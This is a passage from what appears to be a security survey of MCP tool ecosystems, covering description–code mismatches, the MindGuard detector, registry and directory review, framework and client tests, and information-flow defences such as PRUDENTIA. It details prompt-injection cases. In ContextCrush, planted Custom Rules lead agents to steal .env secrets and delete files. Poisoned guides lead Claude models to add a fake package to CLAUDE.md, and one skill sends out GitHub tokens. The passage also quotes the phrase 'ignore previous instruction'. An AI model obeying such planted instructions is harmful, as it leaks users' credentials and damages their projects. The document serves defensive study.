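|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent with the code? | 93 | 4 |
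| Is the description inconsistent with the code? | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with a further round if the answers differ | 192 | 8 |

Anyone who had asked only the first question would have missed more than half of the mismatches because of its wording, even with the same model and evidence. This is a problem for any detector based on a language model, because its verdict also depends on how the model responds to a text.

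The combined method found 97% of the mismatches in the sample of 400 pairs, but the estimated share for the full collection is nearer 83%. Half of the sampled pairs were ones the program had called inconsistent, compared with only about a ninth of the full collection. The program missed 5 mismatches among the 200 sampled pairs it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the roughly 15,100 it passed in total, and the true rate of mismatch among tools with descriptions would be about 13%. These estimates are rough because they depend on just five missed cases.

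Vague descriptions were the hardest to judge. Shi and colleagues also tested the program on 280 mismatches they had deliberately created. It missed 17, and 14 of those were descriptions too vague to check. One real tool was described only as a way to "process some data", when all it did was put two inputs into a fixed sentence. A description like that is hard to prove wrong because it commits the developer to almost nothing. Code can't be vague in this way because it has to make the computer do something specific.

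Li and colleagues used a different method on 10,240 servers. A language model listed the functions in each server's code and in its repository's documents, such as the README file, and a program measured how closely the two lists matched. For about 13% of servers, less than 80% of the functionality matched. The similarity to the estimate above is a coincidence, because this figure is a share of servers and that one is a share of tools.

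The server figure is also weaker evidence about what models read. A README is mainly for people, and the tool descriptions may include things it leaves out. For example, the documents for one trading server in the study don't mention its functions for submitting and cancelling orders. If the server offers these as tools, the model will at least see their names. The method also doesn't cover functions that are documented but missing from the code, which Shi and colleagues found to be the most common kind of mismatch. Li and colleagues don't report checking their results by hand. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, it found 90 of their 197 confirmed mismatches.

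Of the servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars, 53.5% fully matched their documentation, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Popular servers probably do more, so they have more to document. However, the worst mismatches became rarer as popularity rose.

These studies suggest that about one in ten tools has a description that doesn't match its code, and that the cause is usually neglect. *From Docs to Descriptions*, which counted 3,449 wrong explanations of parameters, describes a habit of writing the code first and the description last. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A tool can also be unsafe when its description matches its code, as with the weather company's calendar instruction. Checking for a match requires the source code, which users of a remote server usually can't see.

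### Watching the model instead of the text

Another approach is to look for the text's effect inside the model instead of judging the text itself. In *MINDGUARD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind for attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* reports that several defences against ordinary prompt injection transferred poorly to these attacks.

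MindGuard uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its context as it produces each new token. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the user's request and each tool's entry in the context.
2. When the model writes a tool call, it measures how much attention went to each of these, separately for the name of the tool and for its parameters. It filters out tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean.
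3. It calculates whether a tool that the model isn't calling had an unusually strong influence on the call.
4. If this score is above a threshold, it flags the call and names the tool responsible.

In an attack from Invariant Labs, a calculator's description redirects the user's emails. The agent calls only the email tool, and the call looks normal. But the recipient's address comes from the calculator's description, so the calculator should show a strong influence on the email call, which has nothing to do with arithmetic.

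Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 94% to 99%, a delay of less than a second and no extra model calls. Average precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so the results at particular thresholds are more informative. These are for Qwen3-8b, a small open model:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms with a poisoned tool in the context | False alarms with no poisoned tool |
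|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

If 10 of 1,000 calls were poisoned and the rest came from clean contexts, MindGuard would raise about 13 flags at a threshold of 0.7, and 9 would be correct. That is a far higher share than the scanner's 4 out of 76, although MindGuard flags calls and the scanner flags descriptions.

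It's less clear how well MindGuard would work outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention isn't strictly a cause of what a model does, and that they have no proof that the method works in general. They argue that an attacker would struggle to steer a model without attracting its attention, but they didn't test attackers who tried to. They leave attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation for future work. The detector may also need adjusting for each model, because simplifying the filter in step 2 barely affected the results on some models but cut average precision by 36% on Qwen3-8b.

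MindGuard might also flag honest cross-references as attacks. A description that tells the model to use a sibling tool instead is meant to influence a call to another tool. The low false-alarm rates on clean contexts are encouraging, but they show that MindGuard handles cross-references correctly only if those contexts contained enough of them.

MindGuard also needs access to the model's internal workings. A company can use it on its own model, and anyone can use it on an open model they run, but a developer who reaches a model through a commercial service normally can't. A registry could run it on its own model, but the result would cover only the calls that model made in the test.

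## Checking at the source: server operators, registries and documentation services

Registries and documentation services receive text before any agent reads it. They can spend days checking it, question the author and refuse to publish it, which a host in the middle of a task can't easily do. Some check the text and others just pass it along, and users often can't tell which kind they are using.

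### Delivering a text and vouching for it

A service delivers a text when it stores what somebody wrote and passes it on. It vouches for a text when it makes a claim about it, such as that a named company wrote it or that a reviewer found nothing harmful in it. A medical journal does both, while a post office only delivers, so people have more reason to trust a journal article than a registered letter.

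An encrypted connection shows that a guide came from the documentation service, but it establishes little else about the text. A stranger may have written the guide, and perhaps nobody at the service has read it.

People assume that a service endorses the text it delivers partly because they can see evidence about the service more easily than evidence about the text. A developer choosing a documentation server looks at its download count and perhaps at who founded it. Both are reasonable evidence that the server works and its operator is honest, but not that a guide somebody recently uploaded is safe.

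A model can make the same mistake for a different reason. The host can label a result with the name of the tool that returned it, but the label doesn't show that a stranger wrote some of the text. The user chose the service and may have told the agent to rely on it, so following the guide can look like doing what the user asked.

### Context7: instructions from any library maintainer

Context7 is a documentation service run by the software company Upstash. Coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code use its MCP server to look up current documentation for software libraries. Library maintainers could also add "Custom Rules", which were instructions to help assistants interpret that documentation. In early 2026, researchers at the security firm Noma found that Context7 delivered these rules exactly as the maintainers had written them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes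 AI Development Tools to Attacks* outlines how an attacker could use this:

1. The attacker registers a new library on Context7 with a GitHub account.
2. The attacker writes harmful instructions in the library's Custom Rules.
3. A developer's assistant asks Context7 about the library.
4. Context7 returns the instructions alongside the documentation, and the assistant may act on them with whatever permissions it has on the developer's machine.

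In Noma's demonstration, the assistant searched for `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, and sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled. It then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup. Context7's server worked as designed. A registry reviewing the server's tool descriptions would have found nothing to object to, because the harmful text arrived in a tool's result.

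Context7's roughly 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads were signs of trust in the server as a whole. Noma's researchers warned that attackers could also make a malicious library look credible by manipulating signals such as GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores.

Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February, and on 23 February Upstash deployed a fix that filtered the rules and added other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The fix probably made the attack harder but not impossible, since harmful and legitimate instructions can use the same words.

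Sources disagree about how serious the flaw was. Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), published in August by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a score of 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score comes from the security company VulnCheck because the database had not yet made its own assessment. A day later, Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) described the same entry as "CVSS 9 (Critical)", but that score does not appear in the entry.

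VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* describes a simple attack that works over the internet and requires only basic access. In every category, it rates the harm to the vulnerable system itself as "none" and to other systems as "high". CVSS gives less weight to harm in other systems, which helps explain the medium score. A flaw in a delivery service can therefore get a medium score even if the service's users could lose their passwords and files.

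### Context Hub: two fake packages and 240 runs

Context Hub is an open-source collection of documentation for coding agents, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Contributors propose documents through pull requests (suggested changes to a project's files), and agents fetch the accepted ones through an MCP server. Unlike the Context7 rules, each document needs approval from a human maintainer before it is added.

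LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026) reports a test of what would happen if a bad document got through. Its author, Mickey Shmueli, develops LAP, a rival service that compiles documentation from official specifications and takes no community contributions. He discloses this interest and publishes the counts for every condition.

Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each guide included instructions to install a software package that didn't exist and to add it to `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project guidelines that Claude Code reads when it starts work. The code examples in each guide also used the package. He served the guides from his own machine and never uploaded them to Context Hub.

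He then asked Claude Code to build a small project from each guide, using three Claude models at four levels of reasoning effort, with ten runs for each combination. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the fake package. The table gives the number of runs, out of 40, in which the script found it.

| What the agent did | Guide | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added the fake package to the project's requirements | Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
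| | Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Added it to `CLAUDE.md` | Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| | Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warned the user about it | Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| | Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned anything odd. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but added it anyway. Opus never added it to the requirements or the code, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it listed the package in `CLAUDE.md` as a project dependency. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Opus warned about the Plaid package in 5 of 10 runs at the lowest effort and all 10 at the highest, but in the Stripe runs it edited `CLAUDE.md` once at the lowest effort and four times at the highest.

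The edits to `CLAUDE.md` may be the most worrying result. Developers usually store this file with the project, so colleagues and their agents will later read the stranger's instruction as one of the team's own guidelines, with no label connecting it to Context Hub.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Shmueli's system prompt told the agent always to look up documentation in Context Hub and follow the setup steps there, so an agent that installed the package was partly following instructions. The two guides also differed in structure, so the gap between Plaid and Stripe can't be attributed to how well the models knew each service.

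The test stopped before anyone installed a package. To complete the attack, someone would have to register the fake name on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, and upload harmful code under it. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* relays an experiment that covers this step. Researchers registered several unclaimed package names that appeared in files agents read, then uploaded packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, the server was contacted by a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen other responses followed. The records showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.

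### Would Context Hub's reviewers have caught the documents?

Shmueli's test can't settle this, because he never submitted the guides. His evidence about the review process is indirect. During his audit in March 2026, three pull requests with security improvements, including one to verify content integrity, were open without reviews. Documentation pull requests merged within hours, and some core team members merged their own. A detailed vulnerability report from 12 March had been assigned to a team member but received no public reply.

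Someone may have read the documents even though they were merged quickly, since a short guide may take only minutes to review. Shmueli found no sign of automated scanning for instructions or package names, but SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* quotes him acknowledging that he couldn't be certain what happened internally.

Context Hub also let contributors themselves label a document's source as "official". This is worse than delivering the document without a label, because it makes the document appear to have an endorsement that nobody gave. LAP recommends requiring proof that the contributor controls the company's web domain.

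Looking up each named package on PyPI would have exposed both guides. An attacker could get around this check by registering the package first, but the service could then look at the package's age and owner. A guide's package names are easier to check than its prose because the service can compare them with an outside record.

Documentation services have another advantage over most tool servers. Their guides exist before an agent asks for them, so a service can review each guide once, pin it and deliver only that version. LAP uses only official specifications, which reduces the number of people who could plant harmful content. Those specifications could still contain some, and the method doesn't cover libraries that have no official specification.

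### How common is bad text?

Unlike Noma and Shmueli, who wrote their own malicious text, Li and Gao looked for text that others had already published. On the registry mcp.so, they identified six suspicious tool descriptions among about 8,500 servers whose tools their program could extract. Four were deliberate demonstrations of an attack. The other two came from tools that seem legitimate but could cause "tool confusion", a fault in which the host runs the wrong one of two tools with the same name.

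One of those two tools lists a user's emails. Its description included an instruction to use the `mark_email_as_handled` tool afterwards to remove an email from the inbox. If another server offered a tool with the same name, Cursor would run whichever came first in its list, no matter which one the model chose. Li and Gao reported the behaviour to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

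None of the six descriptions was a confirmed attack. The 18 suspicious servers that Li and Gao found across four registries were mostly demonstrations too. Their program searched for variants of "ignore previous instruction" and for attention-grabbing labels such as "important", both of which a careful attacker would avoid. The results suggest that crude poisoning of tool descriptions was very rare on public registries in the summer of 2025, but they provide little evidence about subtler attempts.

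Skills, a somewhat different case, are packages of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads to do a particular job. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes one that its researchers found in public use. It came from Clawsights, which offered a leaderboard for Claude Code users. The skill told the agent to fetch the user's GitHub access token and send it to the Clawsights website along with a usage report. Datadog judged this to be an attempt to steal credentials.

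A single case shows that such skills exist outside laboratories, but not how common they are. Any rate would also depend on what the auditor counted, because instructions to steal a token are evidence of an attack, while an insecure command may just be a beginner's mistake. Registries can't check every skill either, because, as Datadog Security Labs points out, a skill can arrive inside a code repository that a developer downloads for some other reason.

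### What registries check before listing a server

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry mainly checks that publishers are entitled to the names they use. According to the MCP documentation, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain before they can use the matching name. For example, only someone who controls microsoft.com should be able to publish under `com.microsoft`. The registry also restricts the length and format of free-text fields, and its maintainers can remove malicious servers by hand. They leave security scanning of the servers' code to others.

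Under its moderation policy, the MCP Registry is "quite permissive" and removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A poisoned tool description might count as malware, but the moderators would have to find out about it first. In 2025, the software security company Socket quoted Antanavicius, one of the registry's developers, as saying that the team was deferring countermeasures to tool poisoning until after the first version.

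Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes a May 2026 flaw in the registry's ownership check for container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. If the service storing an image refused the registry's request because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the check. A publisher could then list somebody else's image under their own name. The maintainers' assessment led to a severity rating of "low".

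Anthropic checks more than names. Its Connectors Directory is a catalogue of MCP servers that people can connect to Claude, and Anthropic automatically scans every submission for compliance with its policy. Descriptions must match what the tools do. Anthropic rejects a tool description if it:

- tells Claude to call tools or software that the user didn't request
- interferes with Claude's use of other tools
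- sends Claude to outside sources for instructions on how to behave
- contains hidden or encoded instructions
- tries to override system instructions, promote products or otherwise direct Claude's behaviour in ways unrelated to the tool.

A directory can reasonably set stricter rules than a host. The email tool on mcp.so might fail Anthropic's rules because its description directs the model to another tool, but its developer could reword the description and resubmit the tool. If a host blocked the tool instead, the user would lose it.

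Servers that pass the scan normally appear as "Community" connectors. Anthropic may then choose especially useful ones for "Verified" review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Developers must supply a test account with realistic contents. This testing is more likely to catch a broken tool than one that works but also copies the data somewhere else.

Anthropic has narrowed what it claims for the Verified label. In June 2026, *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security". Anthropic later changed this to testing for quality and compatibility, and added that the connector met the policy "at the time of review". It also warns users that "Verification isn't a security audit". The narrower wording describes a functional test more accurately, but users who see only the checkmark next to a connector's name won't know about it.

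Any connector in the directory can also appear as a suggestion in a user's conversation with Claude when it seems relevant to the task. The user may well take the suggestion as a recommendation, even if the connector has passed only an automatic scan.

OpenAI has a similar directory of plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, and the plugins can include connections to MCP servers. OpenAI has developers scan their tools and correct any wrong annotations, such as a missing read-only label on a read-only tool. The plugin then goes into a queue for review.

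### What happens after an update

Suppose the weather company from the earlier example lists its original, harmless tool in Anthropic's directory. A month later, it adds the instruction to send the user's travel plans with every request. The new description would probably break the directory's rules, but the company wouldn't have to show it to anyone, because Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools by updating the server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the public listing, but not changes to the descriptions Claude reads.

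Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which can bundle skills, commands and servers. It scans every new version and keeps offering the last published version if the new one fails. This is easier for plugins because they consist of files that the directory can copy, while a remote server stays under its developer's control.

But a server's tool list is also text, so a directory can copy it, as OpenAI did for a time. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a reply to jbrodriguez explained that published tool metadata was a "reviewed snapshot", so reconnecting the plugin wouldn't bring in a changed description. In effect, OpenAI was pinning the descriptions for all its users, and the weather company's new instruction wouldn't have reached them until someone had reviewed it.

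Honest developers had to wait as well. In the forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer was holding back small improvements to avoid another 90-day wait, and another complained that re-approval shouldn't take weeks, "let alone months". Delays can also harm security, because a corrected description has to go through the same queue as a malicious one.

OpenAI appears to have relaxed this system since then. According to its guidance on publishing plugins, OpenAI detects changes to a server automatically and publishes eligible updates after they pass automated checks. Developers still have to submit a new package if they change a plugin's skills.

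| Service | Before listing | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Checks that the publisher controls the name | Requires a new version of the entry; leaves security scanning to others |
| Anthropic's directory: connectors | Scans every submission; tests the tools of Verified connectors | Lets developers change tools without resubmitting |
| Anthropic's directory: plugins | Validates and scans the files | Repeats the scan for every version |
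| OpenAI's directory, earlier system | Scans the tools and reviews the submission | Kept the old descriptions until a new review |
| OpenAI's directory, apparent later system | Scans the tools and reviews the submission | Runs automated checks on server changes |

According to the MCP Registry's FAQ, publishers can't change an entry in the official registry once it is public. This gives limited protection for remote servers, because their entries mainly contain the information a client needs to find them. The operator can still change a server's tools without changing its entry.

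OpenAI's snapshot locked the tool list, but calls still went to the developer's live server, as another forum reply noted in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The developer could therefore return any result, including text that a reviewer would have rejected in a description.

Attackers can do at least as well by planting instructions in a tool's results as in its description. Li and Gao tested both on four hosts with three models from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over their 30 combinations of host, model and type of attack, planted instructions succeeded 75% of the time in tool descriptions and 88% of the time in error messages. They ran each combination only five times, so the difference is approximate. Locking the descriptions would still have left error messages open to attack.

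A listing can also change hands without any update from its original publisher. Most registries that Li and Gao studied only link to a server's code on GitHub. GitHub lets anyone claim the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and the new owner can put a different server at the old address. The researchers found 212 listings that someone could have taken over this way. Another 304 pointed to renamed accounts. GitHub redirects the old name to the new one, but only until somebody else claims the old name.

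They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published in setup examples on mcp.so, and five of them still worked. With a working token, an attacker could rewrite the descriptions in the developer's repository, and the listing would look the same.

Li and Gao found the abandoned accounts by following each link and checking whether the GitHub account still existed. A registry could run the same check on all its listings every week without having to judge any prose.

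## Checking in between: clients, frameworks and hosts

A registry may have weeks to check a tool description, but it has no access to the conversation in which an agent will read it. The host has access to that conversation, including the text from every connected server, the user's request, and each tool call the model has written but the host hasn't yet sent. A server's operator has only its own side of the exchange, and a client handles only one server's messages.

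Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in New York, and the agent is about to send the weather company's server a year of travel plans from the user's calendar. A registry could confirm that the tool matches its description, and the server would accept the call as valid. Only the host can compare the call with the question and determine that the calendar data isn't needed to answer it.

The host usually can't get a remote server's source code, so it can't check a tool's description against the code. It also can't follow data after sending it, and it often has only seconds to decide. The framework could do some of the checking, since its code turns a server's tool list into what the model reads.

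### What frameworks do with a poisoned description

In their experiment comparing 18 models, Shaikh and Montaruli also separated the framework's effect from the model's. They tested eleven frameworks, each with more than 500,000 downloads a month, against a baseline that connected directly to the model. They ran all 12 set-ups on the same 45 scenarios between 22 and 24 July 2026. In 26 of these, the planted text was in a tool's description.

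The frameworks executed the models' calls, and a monitored web server stood in for the attacker. A program then checked that server's records and the calls for signs of a successful attack, such as a read of the file with the planted secret. The researchers also reread 1,259 transcripts, including every disputed verdict, and their judgments came to agree with the program's.

| Set-up | Successful attacks / tests with a verdict | Rate |
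|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 37 / 810 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 123 / 742 | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 189 / 808 | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 189 / 806 | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 172 / 726 | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 195 / 810 | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 192 / 792 | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 190 / 754 | 25.2% |
| Direct connection, no framework | 200 / 792 | 25.3% |
| Agno | 190 / 742 | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 179 / 685 | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 257 / 748 | 34.4% |

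The direct connection sits in the middle of a cluster of nine, so eight of the frameworks did about as well as no framework at all. The code explains why. Shaikh and Montaruli traced each tool description from the server's reply to the model's context and found no validation in any of the twelve set-ups. No framework looks for instructions or web addresses, limits the length of a description, or compares a new tool list with the previous one. (The vendors who replied to the researchers consider this somebody else's job.)

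Pydantic AI's rate is lower because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 tests ended before the model had read anything, and the study counted them all as resisted. Without those tests, Pydantic AI's rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is no better than the others. The comparison is rough because the remaining scenarios are a different mix, but an attacker could avoid the rule by choosing another name.

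The rule is absent elsewhere partly because of a change the researchers made. Five frameworks either failed or dropped a tool when two tools had the same name, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. Without that change, some users of those frameworks would have got an error message and not been attacked.

AG2's result is harder to interpret. Its 37 successful attacks consisted of 24 reads of the planted file and 13 calls containing the attacker's address, but nothing reached the monitored server. The models still wrote harmful calls, but AG2's executor, the part that runs them, rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often the agents completed ordinary tasks without an attack, so AG2 might have failed to send legitimate requests too. They warn against choosing it for its low rate.

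One check on text, the validation of tool names, did work. In one scenario, a tool's name contained a message hidden with a line break and a hidden comment. AG2 rejected the name as invalid, and Amazon's model service did the same under seven other frameworks. Names can follow a fixed format, so they are much easier to check than descriptions.

The pooled rates also hide some differences. For each model, we can compare the highest and lowest rates among the nine similar set-ups, and the median gap was 10.2 percentage points. Much of that is probably chance, because nine identical set-ups would typically differ by about 8 points, judging by how often verdicts changed between the study's two runs. But the gap for Llama 4 Maverick was 36.5 points, so the choice of framework can greatly affect a particular model's rate.

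### Seven finished applications

A company that builds an application with a framework can add its own protections. Huang and colleagues tested seven applications in November 2025. They call these applications clients, although products such as Claude Desktop and Cursor are hosts in MCP's terms. The researchers connected each application to a malicious server, made a harmless request such as adding 12 and 12, and watched for warnings, confirmation dialogs and blocked calls.

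They tried four attacks: reading files containing credentials, recording everything the user did with other tools, creating a link that hid its real destination, and getting the application to download and run a script. "Partial" means the attack went ahead with warnings or limitations.

| Application | Reading files | Recording activity | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
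| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Sixteen of the 28 results are "safe", but few of these show that an application checked the text. Five of the seven applications had no static validation of descriptions, while Cline and Gemini CLI had some. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, the files were safe because the model refused to read them. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the deceptive link because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found that no such link could appear. Continue created the link, but users could see the real address by hovering over it.

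The remote script test may partly have measured obedience to the user, since Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to, according to the researchers' notes. The paper also recommends Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work and reports that no attack on Claude Desktop succeeded, which fits poorly with the ratings of "unsafe" for Cline and "partial" for Claude Desktop.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. Their data can't establish this. They write that every client except Gemini CLI used the same model, but their list of set-ups shows Cursor using its default mix of models, Langflow using Claude Opus 4, and Cline using a Grok model as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shaikh and Montaruli ran every framework with nearly every model and found much larger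 differences between models than between frameworks. Still, the terminal and the hover text show that an application can limit an attack by restricting what it allows, without judging the text, and a test of frameworks would miss this.

### Validation and confinement

Shaikh and Montaruli list three framework features that resemble defences but don't inspect tool descriptions: Agno can ask for confirmation before a tool runs, smolagents can run code in a sandbox, and Pydantic AI checks that parameters have the right types. They are right that none of these is validation, which means judging a text before the model reads it. But the first two are confinement, which limits what the agent can do afterwards, whatever the text contained, and they could still prevent harm.

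The case for confinement is that validation makes mistakes. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built rejected fewer than half of their attack scenarios. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests a rule of thumb for designers: anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's text. On this view, a host's developer should ask what the agent could do if it trusted everything it read.

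### Separate names don't make separate contexts

The simplest form of isolation gives each server its own namespace. The host puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, so two tools called `send_email` can't be confused. This would fix the bug that Li and Gao found in Cursor, where a call could go to the wrong server.

Keeping tool names distinct does little against attacks like the calculator's false rule about the email tool, which *MCP-38* calls cross-server tool shadowing, because the model still reads all the text together. A malicious server can also do this through its results, which might gradually change the agent's goal.

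*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) describes two attempts at separation that ran into this limit. One gave each server its own namespace inside a shared context. In the other, the server wrapped its content in markers to show where it came from, but nothing in the protocol carries or recognises such markers. A host can avoid this second problem by adding the markers itself, because then only its own code has to interpret them.

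Running a separate model session for each server and passing only selected results between sessions would isolate the servers more strongly. A malicious weather server could then mislead the session that handles the weather but couldn't rewrite the rules for email. But people connect several servers to one agent because they want data to move between them.

### Fewer powers

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine, with a file system that is read-only except for chosen folders, a list of permitted network addresses and none of the host's passwords. This limits what a server's own code can do.

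It wouldn't have protected the user's files from the poisoned calculator, because the agent itself read them and passed them on. If the calculator ran locally in a container, the network restrictions might stop it from sending the contents further. If it ran on somebody else's computer, the data would already have left the user's machine.

The agent's own powers therefore matter more in such cases. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point to research on hosts that give agents more powerful tools than they need, which lets the agents act beyond what the user intended, particularly in long tasks. If the host had offered no file tools during a session about arithmetic, the calculator's author would have had nothing to steal. A code editor needs file tools, so it also needs a way to let the agent access a file without disclosing its contents.

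### Keeping private data away from outsiders

With information-flow control, the host labels data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before data leaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of location data that may not reach an outside network unless someone has anonymised it.

MCP offers no help with the labels. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* observes, a server has no field in which to declare how sensitive the data it handles may be, and the host has no standard check to compare that with what the agent is about to send. In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental feature to its own agent framework that does this outside the protocol. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub:

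1. The agent reads a public report containing planted instructions. The framework labels the text untrusted and public.
2. The model falls for the instructions and opens a file of passwords. The framework allows this but labels the contents private.
3. The model tries to post the passwords as a public comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call and can ask the user what to do.

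The model was fooled, but the passwords did not leak. However, the framework treats everything after step 2 as private, so it would also block a harmless comment. A more serious weakness, which Microsoft acknowledges, is that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public.

The protection a flow rule gives also depends on which destinations it permits. The signed document tool that Aun and colleagues built got around one such rule by hiding data in requests to a permitted service. Restrictions can also limit what users can do. One company described in *Where Does MCP Security End?* left the masking of sensitive fields out of its finished product to preserve functionality for users.

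### PRUDENTIA, step by step

Even if a system stops leaks, a planted sentence could still get an agent to delete a file or pay the wrong person. Some designs therefore try to keep untrusted text from determining what the agent does. One of them, CaMeL, bases the plan on the user's request alone. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) explains that, as a result, nothing the agent retrieves can change the plan.

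A more flexible design is FIDES, which underlies the GitHub example. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended it into an agent called PRUDENTIA. Suppose a user asks PRUDENTIA to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager, and one of the emails contains planted instructions.

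1. **Label.** Each piece of data gets a label that says whether it is trusted and who may read it. The user's request is trusted and the emails are not.
2. **Hide.** The system stores the text of the emails in variables. The model that plans the work gets only the variables' names.
3. **Process.** The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, write the summary. The summary is still untrusted and can stay in a variable.
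4. **Reveal, if necessary.** If the planning model needs hidden text to choose its next action, it first has to explain why. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, which makes the text trusted, or read it without endorsement, which makes the whole context untrusted.
5. **Check.** Before any call with real consequences, the system checks the labels against a policy.
6. **Ask.** If the call breaks the policy, it goes ahead only with the user's approval.

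Data derived from two sources gets a label that combines the restrictions of both. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

The policy at step 5 has two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a call if the model chose both the call and any sensitive arguments, such as the recipient, in a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule permits a call that sends data out if every recipient is already allowed to read that data. A call that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two rules.

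In the example, the planning model picks the email tool and the manager's address before it has read any of the emails. The planted instructions might corrupt the summary, but they can't change where it is sent. Ordinary code handles the labels and the policy, so a deceived model can't bypass them.

### How much it protects and what it costs

Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab that contain planted instructions. The attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never succeeded against PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent and never had to prompt the user.

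These conditions were favourable, because upvoting a post doesn't require reading it. AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, is more demanding. No attack succeeds there either, but Kolluri and colleagues say this follows from the design and from their assumption that a user would reject any harmful call, so the result isn't an independent test. Costa and colleagues report that the earlier FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Some attacks got through without the policy checks, so hiding the text is evidently not enough by itself.

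The drawbacks depend heavily on the model. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. The last two columns count requests to the user across all completed tasks. The simple agent in that comparison asks the user before every call that has consequences.

| Model | No protection | PRUDENTIA, nobody to ask | PRUDENTIA, free to ask | Requests, simple agent | Requests, PRUDENTIA |
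|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 42.5% | 61.4% | 59.4 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 59.1% | 69.8% | 48.2 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 48.6 | 19.2 |
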